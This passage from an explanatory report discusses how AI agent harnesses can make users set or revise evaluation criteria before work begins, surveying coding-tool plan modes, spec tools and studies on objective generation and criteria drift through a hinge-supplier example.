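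2. **Refining the codebook.** An agent may propose categories or point out passages that don't fit, but a person accepts, changes or rejects each proposal, and the system stores the rationale.
3. **Validating the codebook.** Once the categories are fixed, people discuss them with interviewees, colleagues or others involved in the field to find out whether they make sense to them too.

The harness keeps the rules of the method and the field's concepts in layers that agents can read but not change. Only a person can issue a new version. One agent helps develop the categories, and another, which shares no context with the first, applies them to the interviews. This separation imitates the use of an independent coder and lets someone inspect the second agent's use of the categories separately from their development. The second agent cannot start until the system holds a record that people have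 validated the codebook. This is the same gate as in the pseudocode, except that it checks for a validation record instead of the buyer's criteria.

Citing decades of research on automation, Lehle and Kaesmayr argue that people monitor a machine less actively as it becomes more reliable, which weakens oversight that depends on catching errors during a run. This is one reason to require a decision before the run, which doesn't depend on that kind of attention. However, people can become careless at this checkpoint too. The software can verify that a validation record exists, but a tired researcher could sign one without having held the discussion.

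The rest of the case is meant to hold however capable agents become. Lehle and Kaesmayr define a step as non-delegable when the criteria for doing it adequately themselves express human authority over the method. If an agent takes over such a step, the result fails those criteria regardless of its quality. Voting works the same way, since a program that predicted every citizen's vote correctly would still not have held an election.

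The argument is sound for steps like voting, but it depends on the definition, which the three junctures don't fit equally well. Validation fits best because its purpose is to find out whether certain people agree, and an agent's agreement wouldn't show that. The case for the codebook is weaker because Lehle and Kaesmayr require a category to be defensible by argument, and an agent could offer a defence that other researchers accept. They object that delegating the background knowledge would replace a scope that someone authored with one that software retrieved, but this is a loss only if authorship already mattered. The quality criteria they name for the method itself are documentation of the procedure and traceability, and an agent that kept good logs might meet both.

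Their claim therefore holds only where a method, rule or institution makes human authorship part of the step, and people can change such rules. If a town's rules require councillors to set the criteria for a tender, the councillors would break those rules by leaving the task to an agent, even one that would choose better criteria. The furniture workshop has no such rule. It needs hinges that keep the bench running, so the supplier comparison would serve its purpose if an agent could reliably name criteria that the owner would endorse. The agent might also predict how the owner would weigh cost against risk. An owner who wanted to make that decision personally would still lose something, which is a reason to value epistemic agency, but a supplier comparison doesn't by its nature require the owner to decide.

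Lehle and Kaesmayr report no empirical test and make no claim about how the design affects practitioners' work. They note that using the design in another field would require working out the junctures there from scratch. The audit log is useful even to someone who rejects the argument from definition. It links every coding decision to the human decisions and versions behind it, without relying on the agent's account of its own reasoning, which may misrepresent what produced the output.

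They suggest that the design could support compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, though they don't claim that it is sufficient. The article requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, but it doesn't specify how. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations begin to apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026 until an amendment took effect in July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment, so an agent that compares hinge suppliers would probably not be among them.

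### What current products require

Most documented products that make an agent stop and consult the user first are coding tools. They differ in whether the harness enforces the stop and whether they ask the user for criteria or only for approval.

| Feature | Is the stop enforced? | What does the user provide? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan mode in Claude Code (Anthropic) | Yes, once the mode is on, with one exception | Approval of a plan |
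| Plan mode in Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes, once the mode is on | Answers about goals, then a review of the plan |
| Claude's multiple-choice questions | Yes, but the model decides whether to ask | Whatever the model asks for |
| Spec Kit (GitHub) | Optional, and partly left to the model | Answers about gaps, then a check of the requirements |
| Feature specs in Kiro | Optional, as one setting removes the approvals | Approval of requirements that Kiro drafted |
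| Outcomes for Claude agents | Yes, once a developer chooses the feature | Criteria |
| Goals in Claude Code and Codex | There is no stop | A condition for finishing |

#### Plan modes

In plan mode, a coding agent studies the task and proposes a plan before it changes anything. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code blocks edits to the user's source files until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the option to bypass permissions is available. Users can turn on plan mode for a single request or make it the default for a project, and they can edit the plan in a text editor before approving it. At the approval prompt, they can go ahead or keep planning, but they aren't asked how they will judge the result. Shift+Tab, which normally switches modes, approves the plan while the prompt is open, so users can approve a plan by accident.

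In *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) describe a read-only mode in which Google's agent asks questions to clarify the user's goals before it proposes a strategy. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends a similar optional mode for complex or ambiguous tasks. It also advises users to include a goal and a "done when" condition in their prompts, but Codex will work without either.

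Plan modes suit programming, where the most important step is changing a file. Comparing suppliers is mostly reading, so an agent in a read-only plan mode could go through every catalogue and rank the suppliers before the buyer had approved anything.

#### Structured questions

Claude has a tool for asking the user one to four questions, each with two to four options. The harness then pauses the run for as long as the application takes to return an answer. Anthropic specifies that Claude writes the questions and options, and that developers cannot add their own questions to this flow. Users therefore get to choose a criterion only if Claude asks about one. An application can also let users type their own answers, and the guide gives "i don't know" as one example.

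Recent versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in auto mode, which approves actions automatically. Anthropic says this mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Claude still asks them when the user's prompt explicitly relies on Claude asking.

The developers of mux, another coding tool, considered using code to block any plan that contained open questions until the agent had asked the user a question. They decided against this for the time being because code could not safely recognise open questions in prose or reliably write the answer options. They relied on instructions to the model instead. Both problems arise when the model's text triggers the gate. A gate that checks for a criteria record does not have to interpret prose, and a developer can prepare its form in advance.

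#### Specification-first tools

Kiro divides the development of a feature into requirements, design and tasks. It drafts each requirement in a fixed pattern, "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]", so that developers can turn it into a test (Kiro, *Feature Specs*). The design follows once the user has confirmed the requirements (Kiro, *Requirements-First*). The requirements serve as evaluation criteria, but the user mostly approves what the software has written. A setting called Quick Spec generates the requirements, design and tasks without these approvals, although the user still answers clarifying questions at the start (Kiro, *Specs*).

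Kiro's optional analysis samples several interpretations of each requirement and, where they differ, asks the user which one they meant. Kiro's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)* gives the example of "remove the record", which could mean deleting it permanently or only marking it as deleted. The same method might show the hinge buyer that "reliable" could refer to delivery dates or to defects.

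Spec Kit has a full sequence of steps for important features and a shorter one, without the clarifying questions, for small features. In the full sequence, a reviewer ticks a box for each quality the requirements must have, such as completeness and clarity. Before building anything, the agent reads these boxes "as a gate", in GitHub's words, and if any are empty, it asks the user whether to proceed anyway. The clarifying step consists of written instructions to the agent, which allow the user to skip it after a warning that this makes later rework more likely.

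#### Rubrics and completion conditions

The product closest to the buyer's form is a beta feature for developers who build on Claude. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* says that developers who use it must supply a rubric, a document of scoring criteria, and that the agent starts work when it receives the rubric. The harness then sets up a grader, which scores the result against each criterion in a separate context and returns comments to the agent for another attempt. The default limit is three rounds. The system also confirms the definition with an identifier and a time, which are part of the record a gate should leave.

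However, the developer's program sends the rubric, and it could send the same one for every buyer. Anthropic also suggests that someone without a rubric could have Claude analyse a good example and turn the analysis into criteria. The feature therefore guarantees that criteria exist before the work starts, but not that the person who needs the result chose them. Developers also don't have to use the feature, since the same agents can work in ordinary conversation.

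In Claude Code and Codex, users can type /goal followed by a condition for when the work is finished. In Claude Code, a second model checks the condition after each turn, but Anthropic notes that this model uses only what has appeared in the conversation and doesn't open files. A condition such as "the report compares delivery records" would define when the agent should stop, but not how much those records should count relative to price.

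OpenAI also recommends Goals for research, and advises users to define the standard of evidence before the investigation begins. In its example, Codex tries to reproduce the results of a finance paper, and the Goal requires a report that separates what Codex reproduced, what it only approximated, what it could not replay exactly and what remains uncertain. Codex can draft such a Goal from a plain description, and the user can tighten the success condition before activating the Goal. A buyer could use this to set the standard for a supplier comparison in advance, but would have to remember to do so, because Codex will start the search without a Goal.

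## Who proposes the criteria the user chooses from

When a gate makes the agent wait until the buyer has entered some criteria, the form could offer an empty box, a ready-made list, or suggestions that a model writes for that purchase. Which of these the form uses affects which criteria the buyer thinks of, and so which supplier the agent recommends.

### Four ways to fill the form

In the simplest form, the buyer types criteria into a blank field. This suits an experienced purchaser, who already knows what to ask about hinges and would find a list of suggestions slow. A newcomer might type only "price" because nothing else occurs to them. The buyer has then set the standard, but it covers little, and the agent has to decide the rest.

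With a fixed list, everyone chooses from the same criteria, such as price, punctuality, defect rate and distance. The newcomer sees criteria they would have missed, and because the list stays the same from one purchase to the next, colleagues can inspect it and argue for changes. But whoever wrote the list has the most influence over the standard. That could be a purchasing department or the company that sells the tool, and neither is likely to know that this workshop has no storeroom.

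An AI-generated list can take such details into account. A model given information about the missing storeroom might suggest "accepts small, frequent orders". The buyer gets more relevant options with very little effort, but the model chooses the criteria on the list, their wording and their order. It may also leave out criteria it doesn't normally use. If the two agents in Sharma and Suchdev's comparison had offered menus that matched their growth rankings, one would have listed risk-adjusted growth and the other the pace of growth. Someone who saw only one menu might not have thought of the alternative.

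In the fourth arrangement, the buyer writes a list first and the AI suggests additions. This takes longer than clicking on suggestions, but the list starts from the buyer's own criteria and the buyer still gets help filling gaps. The harness can enforce the order by hiding all suggestions until the buyer has saved a first version.

### What people leave out of their own lists

The main argument for suggestions is that people forget much of what they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested this with business students in *Generating Objectives* (2008). They use "objective" to mean anything a person wants to achieve by making a decision, which covers both goals and criteria.

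Participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school or a summer internship. They then saw a master list of 28 to 31 objectives and ticked the ones relevant to them. Finally, they matched the ticked items to their own lists and ranked or rated their importance. The figures below are averages per person.

| Decision | Participants | Objectives ticked | Already on the person's own list | Recognised only on the master list |
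|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (weekend executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, people had missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later ticked. The internship students were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through, but they did no better.

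The missing objectives were not trivial. On a nine-point scale, the internship students rated them 6.8 for importance on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of themselves. The executive students ranked their top ten objectives a week after the exercise, when they were less likely to remember which ones had been on their own lists. Thirty-five per cent of them ranked first an objective they had failed to write down.

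Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate, a disc-drive maker that was combining about a dozen acquired firms into one software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each and merged their answers into 39 specific objectives. On average, each executive named 14 of them, or 36 per cent, although the group agreed that the full list described what the company wanted to achieve.

Ticking an item is easier than thinking of it, so some people may have decided an objective mattered because they saw it on the master list. Bond and colleagues doubt that participants ticked extra items to look thorough, because the answers were anonymous and people rated the added objectives highly. The internship students also discriminated between items, giving an average rating of only 4.7 to improving their communication skills, which few of them had ticked. Still, nobody can tell from these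 ratings whether a student had forgotten an objective or adopted it after seeing it on the list. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether a longer list leads to a better decision.

For the hinge buyer, this evidence counts against offering only a blank field. A list can bring out many more criteria, but in these studies people always saw the list after writing their own criteria.

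### How suggestions can narrow the search

Showing people examples at the start may cause them to miss more of their own objectives. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 158 students listed their objectives for choosing a business school. One group started with a blank page, and another with a page that gave four examples: school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of the core marketing course. When the students later saw a master list of objectives, those given examples recognised an average of 10.8 that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for those given a blank page.

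The paper links this to anchoring, the tendency for what people see first to bias their later judgements towards it. Memory researchers have found a related effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Three of the four examples concerned reputation or ranking, so they may have kept students thinking about prestige. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Students who saw no examples came up with an average of 2.24 of those four objectives. If the students who saw the examples didn't count them as their own objectives, the scoring alone could explain most of the gap.

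Challenging people directly worked better than giving them examples. In another experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship and then had a chance to add more. Those simply asked to review their lists added an average of 0.55 objectives. Those who first read that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives, and that the missing ones matter just as much, added 2.77. When the same message ended with a request for at least nine more, students added 4.87. They rated the additions about as important as their original objectives (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9), so they apparently weren't padding their lists.

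A form could use this technique without any knowledge of hinges. After the buyer enters two criteria, it could display a note that most people miss about half of what matters to them, with a prompt for two more. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double the first list, and recommend consulting a ready-made one only after thinking about the decision independently. Their recommendation is the best available support for putting the user's list before the AI's additions, but none of their experiments compared showing a full master list first with showing it afterwards, and none involved AI.

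People move towards AI suggestions in other judgements. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on pathology experts who made their own estimate, then a final one after seeing an AI recommendation. On a scale from 0 (keeping one's own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), the average was 0.51, and time pressure seemed to increase the shift towards the AI. Moving halfway towards good advice can be sensible when there is a correct answer. There is no correct answer to how much price matters relative to punctuality, so the buyer has less reason to move towards the AI's suggestion, but also less basis for resisting it if the AI presents its list confidently.

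Image editing offers a closer human parallel to AI-generated criteria. A request to make a photograph "more dramatic" does not specify whether to change the contrast, the lighting or the colour, just as "better" does not specify how to compare suppliers. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) presents Atelier, an editor in which a model reads the image and the request, then proposes sliders with starting values. Twelve experienced users worked with these sliders and with controls they set up themselves. They strongly preferred the AI's selection and said it helped them explore, but reported feeling significantly less in control.

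Participants could change or remove any slider, and many adjusted the proposals substantially. In interviews, they said they had little insight into why the model chose particular controls and values. Their answers about control were more mixed when they compared the two versions directly, and twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the result suggests that letting the hinge buyer edit a list of criteria may not be enough to make the choice feel like their own. A short reason beside each suggestion ("you have no storeroom, so late deliveries stop work") might help, although Amin and colleagues did not test this.

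### When a pause for talk gives the AI more influence

Some tools have no form and let the user and the agent discuss the task before work begins. In an experiment, Kim and colleagues traced which speaker introduced each requirement and found that this discussion can give the user less say.

The simulated sessions had two versions. In the first, the assistant could choose at each point whether to send a message or use a tool. In the second, it had to send a message before every tool call. Across 288 runs, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 24.5 per cent in the first version to 42.9 per cent in the second.

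Kim and colleagues explain that the compulsory message gave the assistant a chance to set out plans and propose next steps. Without that rule, the assistant mostly wrote after using a tool, usually to report what it had done. The rule also lengthened conversations from 13.7 turns to 17.0 on average. In a conversation about buying hinges, the agent might say before its first search that it will look for suppliers with at least 95 per cent punctuality and a two-year guarantee. If the buyer replies "fine", the buyer has accepted two criteria that the agent proposed.

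In a second manipulation, the assistant's share of the requirements also rose, from 30.65 to 51.47 per cent, when the simulated user could steer with open questions, such as asking the assistant to "look into those topics". A user can therefore take an active part and still leave the assistant to turn a vague interest into a definite standard.

The users were simulated, and real buyers might object more often, or agree to everything if they were in a hurry. Only stated requirements count, so part of the increase may come from choices the assistant would otherwise have made silently. In that case the extra message would help the buyer, who can object more easily to a stated condition than to a hidden one.

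Even so, the result gives designers a reason not to assume that every pause helps the user. A rule that the agent must speak before acting gives the agent a turn to speak, whereas the gate in the earlier pseudocode waits for the buyer to enter something. The gate would lose much of this advantage if the model filled in the form and the buyer only had to press the button.

### Keeping authorship with the user

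Designers can let an AI make suggestions while keeping them separate from the user's decisions. *MAIA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to people who want to commission a picture but don't know how to describe it to an artist. One participant wanted a laid-off truck driver shown as "a ghost in his own machine" but gave no medium, size or colours.

MAIA asks questions about eight aspects of the commission, including lighting, composition and intended use. It gives each aspect one of four labels: not yet addressed, inferred by the AI, stated or confirmed by the user, or left to the artist. An inferred detail remains a guess until the user confirms it. MAIA cannot finish the brief until the user has confirmed each of the five visual aspects or left it to the artist. Every open question comes with at least five options, each with an explanation, and an "Other" field where users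 can write their own answer.

Sixteen people without art training used both MAIA and an ordinary chat assistant running on the same model. They rated support for their thinking at 6.02 out of 7 with MAIA and 4.33 with the chat assistant. One said that the system had raised the medium and size, which "was not a consideration I had". But Wang and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two in how much people felt they owned the brief or had creative agency. One participant didn't care whether the brief was "mine", because only the final picture mattered.

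The study was too small to rule out an effect on ownership. It also compared the whole system with a plain chat, so the structured questions might explain the improved support. A second agent checks whether the first has added unratified details, but both run on the same model, so they could make the same mistakes. The second agent required a revision in four of the 14 sessions with saved logs. A hinge form could avoid relying on a model's judgement here, because the harness would store each suggested criterion as tentative and only a click by the buyer could change its status.

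*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes MyScholarQA, a tool that lets users review an AI's proposals before a research agent writes its report. The tool infers a researcher's interests from a set of papers, then proposes actions for each question, such as finding papers on a subtopic or adding a section on metrics. Users can edit or switch off any action, and coloured highlights in the report show where the tool followed the actions they kept. These actions are more like instructions than criteria, but some determine how the tool interprets an ambiguous question.

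In 90-minute interviews, 21 researchers tried the tool on their own questions and were satisfied with 73 per cent of what they judged. Their most common complaint about the proposed actions, at 43.8 per cent, was that an action was too specific and would restrict the report too much. Some wanted to add their own actions, and one wanted to emphasise certain actions over others, much as the hinge buyer does with weights. Users also disliked the clarifying questions in other research tools because they had to explain their needs again each time. Reviewing a list took less effort, though the model still proposed what was on it.

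Balepur and colleagues also asked four language models to predict which profiles, actions and results these users would like. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. The models might do better with more training data, but for now, having a tool screen its own suggestions is a poor substitute for showing them to the user.

The gate's record of which criteria the buyer typed and which the AI suggested may also affect how other people judge the work. Kim and colleagues showed a similar record to two graduate students acting as teaching assistants, who reviewed how two students had used AI for an assignment. After seeing who had introduced each requirement, the reviewers changed their estimates of the students' reliance on AI in three of four cases. They still disagreed about what it meant, and one gave a student a mark of 0 while the other left the same student's mark at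 100.

Labels can also misrepresent how much thought went into a choice. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) compared students who accepted AI suggestions with students who adapted them. On evaluating the information, the two groups averaged 1.44 and 1.61 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reasons students gave for their decisions were more informative than whether they had edited the text. Similarly, a buyer who changes "punctuality" to "on-time delivery" has edited a suggestion but may not have considered it.

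The opposite mistake can occur when the buyer types a criterion they got from an earlier AI message, which would then be labeled as the buyer's alone. Saving the buyer's first list before any suggestions appear avoids some of this confusion by recording what the buyer already had in mind.

### Whether choosing from a menu is a real choice

Someone might object that none of this helps if the menu gives people a false sense of how much they are deciding. Ji (2026) makes a version of this objection about life-shaping decisions in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for facing a transformative and irrevocable decision while aware of the life one is giving up. A person can also drift into a future through circumstance or momentum. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting look like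 opting, because they rank the paths and make one seem realistic or desirable before the person chooses.

Ji gives the example of a student who picks computer science when AI seems to make the degree more valuable, while AI is also reorganising the entry-level jobs the degree leads to. More courses wouldn't solve this problem. For Ji, the illusion "can arise amid abundant options", since what matters is whether people can understand, revise and contest the terms on which the options are offered.

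Choosing a hinge supplier is neither transformative nor irrevocable, so Ji's argument applies only in part. A form can still settle what the decision is about before the buyer sees it. This objection partly applies to a blank field too, because a buyer who types the first thing that comes to mind may also be drifting. Bond and colleagues' results also show that a menu can help people find more of what they care about. The same menu can still keep them within a question that someone else has framed.

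A designer who wants to give the buyer a real choice of criteria can start by accepting ones that aren't on the list. An "Other" field does this only if the agent looks for evidence on the buyer's entry and gives it the weight the buyer assigned, as it would for a listed criterion. If the agent can score suppliers only on the listed criteria, typing "will repair old hinges" doesn't affect the scores.

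The buyer also needs to see how a choice would affect the results. Before the search, the form could state that choosing price alone means the agent won't look at delivery records. It could also use invented figures to show how changing the weights can reverse a ranking. MyScholarQA's highlights show the effect of each approved action, but only after the report is written. They can also mislead. Some users assumed that a report contained nothing on an action when the tool had only failed to highlight it.

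Finally, the buyer must be able to reject the question. The workshop might do better to split its order between suppliers A and B, or to rent storage so that a late delivery no longer stops work at the bench. The buyer would not find either option in a list of criteria for picking one supplier. MAIA's users could answer freely on any of its eight aspects, but the designers had fixed those aspects, and some participants wanted to skip the structured prompts and enter details directly. The hinge form could include an option such as "this is the wrong question", which would let the buyer rewrite the request before the agent starts searching.

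## Changing criteria after seeing results

People often learn what they want by looking at results, so users who must choose criteria at the start may have to state a standard they don't have yet. A buyer can type any criterion into the form, or even reject its question, but still has to answer before seeing any delivery records. Better suggestions can remind the buyer of what matters in most purchases, but they can't account for an odd fact in one supplier's records that changes the buyer's mind.

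### How people's criteria changed as they graded

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They had built EvalGen, a tool for checking large numbers of outputs from a language model. A model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. The model then writes several small true-or-false tests for each criterion. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match those marks.

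Nine people who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They started with 100 tweets and the well-known people, companies or other entities, up to three per tweet, that a model had extracted from each. Five of the nine added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

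Another participant noticed that some outputs repeated a hashtag such as "#Nike" while others just said "Nike", and had to decide whether leaving out the hashtag was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Two people found it useful to grade some outputs before choosing any criteria, but grading first didn't settle the criteria. Participants kept refining them and sometimes changed earlier grades.

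Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that longer sessions would have changed this, because participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced. However, a study of nine people in one short session can't show whether criteria eventually settle. The participants' first lists were incomplete but gave them a reasonable start. Eight of the nine were pleased that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and participants typically removed a few and added one or two of their own. This is a reason to let the hinge buyer's first answer on the form begin the search without making it binding to the end.

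### Learning or overfitting

The participants who relaxed "all" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have loosened it to match what the model happened to produce. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this kind of change is real drift and how much is overfitting. In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A criterion can have the same fault if it describes the few outputs someone has seen instead of what makes an output good.

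Researchers interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each participant read a request to an AI system, such as one for dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models went through the same two steps.

Some changes to the criteria look like learning. One dietitian saw an answer that recommended potentially harmful diets and added a criterion excluding those diets by name. Another objected to the phrase "likely high" for added sugar and required the answer to say "high" above a stated threshold. Both dietitians already had the professional knowledge behind their new criteria but had no reason to write it down until an answer went wrong.

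Other changes were more closely tied to the answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before seeing any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Their criteria about asking the client follow-up questions went from an average of 2.6 to 0.6, but the second figure counts only new and revised criteria, so they hadn't necessarily dropped the earlier ones. Experts, lay people and models all began to write criteria for features that appeared in the answers, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The models did this most. They described what the answers contained and, unlike the people, did not add criteria about what was missing or wrong.

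The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because everyone saw the answers second and some of the new criteria might have come from extra time to think. Szymanski and colleagues also didn't test whether either set of criteria led to better judgements. They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output and then, if resources allow, return to look for errors and omissions. Lay users can contribute later, while they try out the system, since their role is to say how well an answer works for them. The hinge buyer is an expert on the workshop but a lay user of hinges, which suggests writing down the workshop's needs first and allowing for changes after learning about the hinges.

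Seeing more outputs doesn't always improve people's standards. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. The participants merged several criteria into a few intuitive judgements and treated dense text and long lists of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. A buyer who reads ten supplier reports could similarly come to prefer the longest.

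Standards can also shift over months without anyone deciding to change them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of unchanged models, where voters could answer that "both are bad". The share of such votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, and the average trend was 1.40 percentage points a month. Someone tracking any one of those 17 would have concluded that it was getting worse. Subtracting the monthly change on pairs that didn't include a given model reduced the average trend to 0.19 points, so most of the rise was common to the judging as a whole.

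A simple check is to judge some old outputs again alongside the new ones. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a version of this for research ideas. The same people rated ideas in two waves, with control ideas included to measure how far each person's standard had moved, and one analysis subtracted that shift from the person's later ratings. Suppose the hinge buyer gave a supplier report 7 out of 10 in spring and gives the same report 6 in autumn. A new report that scores 6 in autumn would have scored about 7 by the spring standard. The correction makes the two seasons comparable, but it doesn't show which standard was better.

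### When the criterion follows the favourite

People who choose criteria after seeing the options can pick criteria that favour the option they already like. They may do this without noticing, because each criterion can sound reasonable by itself.

The best-known evidence comes from hiring. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen had participants evaluate applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs. When the job was police chief, the applicant's gender changed whether participants considered toughness or communication skills important, in a way that favoured the man. It didn't change how they rated the applicant on those qualities. In a further experiment, participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender showed no discrimination. These results would strongly support fixing criteria early if the bias were reliable.

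A much larger replication did not find the original pattern. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, combined materials from the first 2005 experiment and a related one from 2007, and registered their analyses in advance. Male evaluators slightly preferred the female candidate, by 0.128 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no preference (0.018 in favour of the man). Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected the men to discriminate against the woman. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria. Participants who considered themselves highly objective did shift the criteria, but in the opposite direction from the original experiment, in favour of women.

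Attitudes may have changed in the 15 years between the studies. Participants may also have guessed the purpose, since those who had taken part in a similar study before were more likely to favour women. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* repeated another experiment from the 2007 paper with male students in Japan and found no significant effects. Neither replication repeated the experiment on committing to criteria first. But that experiment found that commitment removed a bias, and the evidence for that bias now looks unreliable, so it would be unwise to base the argument for early criteria on that experiment.

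Better support comes from a 2019 experiment by Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues re-analysed. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about two studies comparing home care with day care. One study assigned children at random, the other matched similar children statistically, and they reached different conclusions. Participants who hadn't committed to a standard tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. This tendency disappeared among participants who had to say which method was more valid before they learned the results.

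The participants in Ebersole's experiment adjusted their standards to fit what they already believed rather than what they hoped to find. Tierney and colleagues note that this can be rational, since a surprising result is some evidence that a study went wrong. Committing to criteria first makes people judge the method separately from the conclusion, which is useful when they want the evidence to be able to change their minds. The experiment concerned scientific evidence, so its relevance to a supplier comparison is indirect. Still, a buyer who has always believed that supplier A is better could easily decide, after reading the records, that A's strengths are what matter.

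### Revising criteria on the record

The buyer can get most of the benefit of both approaches by committing to provisional criteria and changing them openly. The agent first produces a small sample of results under version 1 of the criteria. If the buyer learns something from the sample, the buyer writes version 2 and gives a reason for the change, and the harness keeps both versions. The buyer or the agent then judges every result under version 2, including those already judged under version 1.

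Parts of this procedure are already familiar. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to the way teachers adjust a marking scheme as they discover common errors, then regrade earlier work. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users refine criteria on a subset of their data before applying them to the rest. Fifteen practitioners used it for 131 evaluations. When they refined an evaluation, they sometimes changed the criteria, sometimes their own judgements and sometimes the AI model acting as judge. Any of these changes can make the person and the model agree, and a record of them shows what changed when a high agreement score alone would not.

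Here is an example with invented numbers. The workshop has widened its search, and the agent has found 60 possible hinge suppliers. The buyer's goal is to keep the assembly bench running. Version 1 of the criterion accepts a supplier if at least 95 per cent of its orders arrive on the agreed day. The agent writes profiles for a sample of ten suppliers.

After reading six profiles, the buyer notices that supplier 2 is usually punctual but once delivered 15 days late, while supplier 3 misses more dates but has never been more than a day late. The bench always holds enough hinges for two days, so only a longer delay stops work. Under version 2, a supplier qualifies if no order in the past year was more than two days late, and the buyer records the two-day stock as the reason for the change.

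The last column of the table shows what happens if the buyer makes the same change mentally after the sixth profile and carries on without going back.

| Supplier | Orders on the agreed day | Longest delay | Version 1 | Version 2 | Unrecorded change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1 day | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 96% | 15 days | Accept | **Reject** | Accept |
| 3 | 93% | 1 day | Reject | **Accept** | Reject |
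| 4 | 97% | 2 days | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 5 | 88% | 9 days | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6 | 95% | 6 days | Accept | **Reject** | Accept |
| 7 | 91% | 2 days | Reject | **Accept** | Accept |
| 8 | 99% | 1 day | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 9 | 85% | 12 days | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 10 | 94% | 4 days | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The second version rejects suppliers 2 and 6, which the first accepted, and accepts suppliers 3 and 7, which the first rejected. Both versions accept five suppliers, so someone who saw only the totals would think nothing had changed.

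The unrecorded change produces a list that matches neither version of the criterion. It keeps suppliers 2 and 6, whose long delays prompted the new criterion. It also rejects supplier 3 and accepts supplier 7, which is worse on both measures, only because the buyer read about supplier 3 before changing the criterion and about supplier 7 afterwards. A colleague reading the final list could not discover this. Because the form still contains version 1, the agent would also judge the other 50 suppliers by a criterion the buyer has abandoned.

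Sticking to version 1 avoids this confusion but has a drawback too. One participant in the EvalGen study twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Judging everything again avoids this problem because the earlier verdicts change along with the later ones, but it may take extra work. An agent that collected only punctuality percentages under version 1 would have to search again for the length of each delay.

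Re-judging also makes it harder to adjust a criterion to suit a favourite. Suppose the buyer likes the sales representative at supplier 5 and lowers the original threshold from 95 to 88 per cent to let that supplier in. The new threshold accepts all ten suppliers except number 9, so it obviously no longer narrows the choice much. Re-judging would not expose a cleverer change, such as requiring a supplier within 20 kilometres when only supplier 5 is that close. The record would at least show that the buyer added the requirement after reading the profiles, and a colleague could ask whether the stated reason would have seemed as good if another supplier had been nearby.

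The buyer can check for overfitting with profiles that played no part in the revision. Before applying version 2 to the other 50 suppliers, the buyer could read five of their profiles, decide which seem acceptable for keeping the bench running, and compare those decisions with version 2's verdicts. If they mostly agree, the criterion probably captures something the buyer cares about. If they don't, it may describe only the first ten suppliers. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing users varied tasks so that their criteria don't become too specific.

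### When to fix the criteria and when to leave them open

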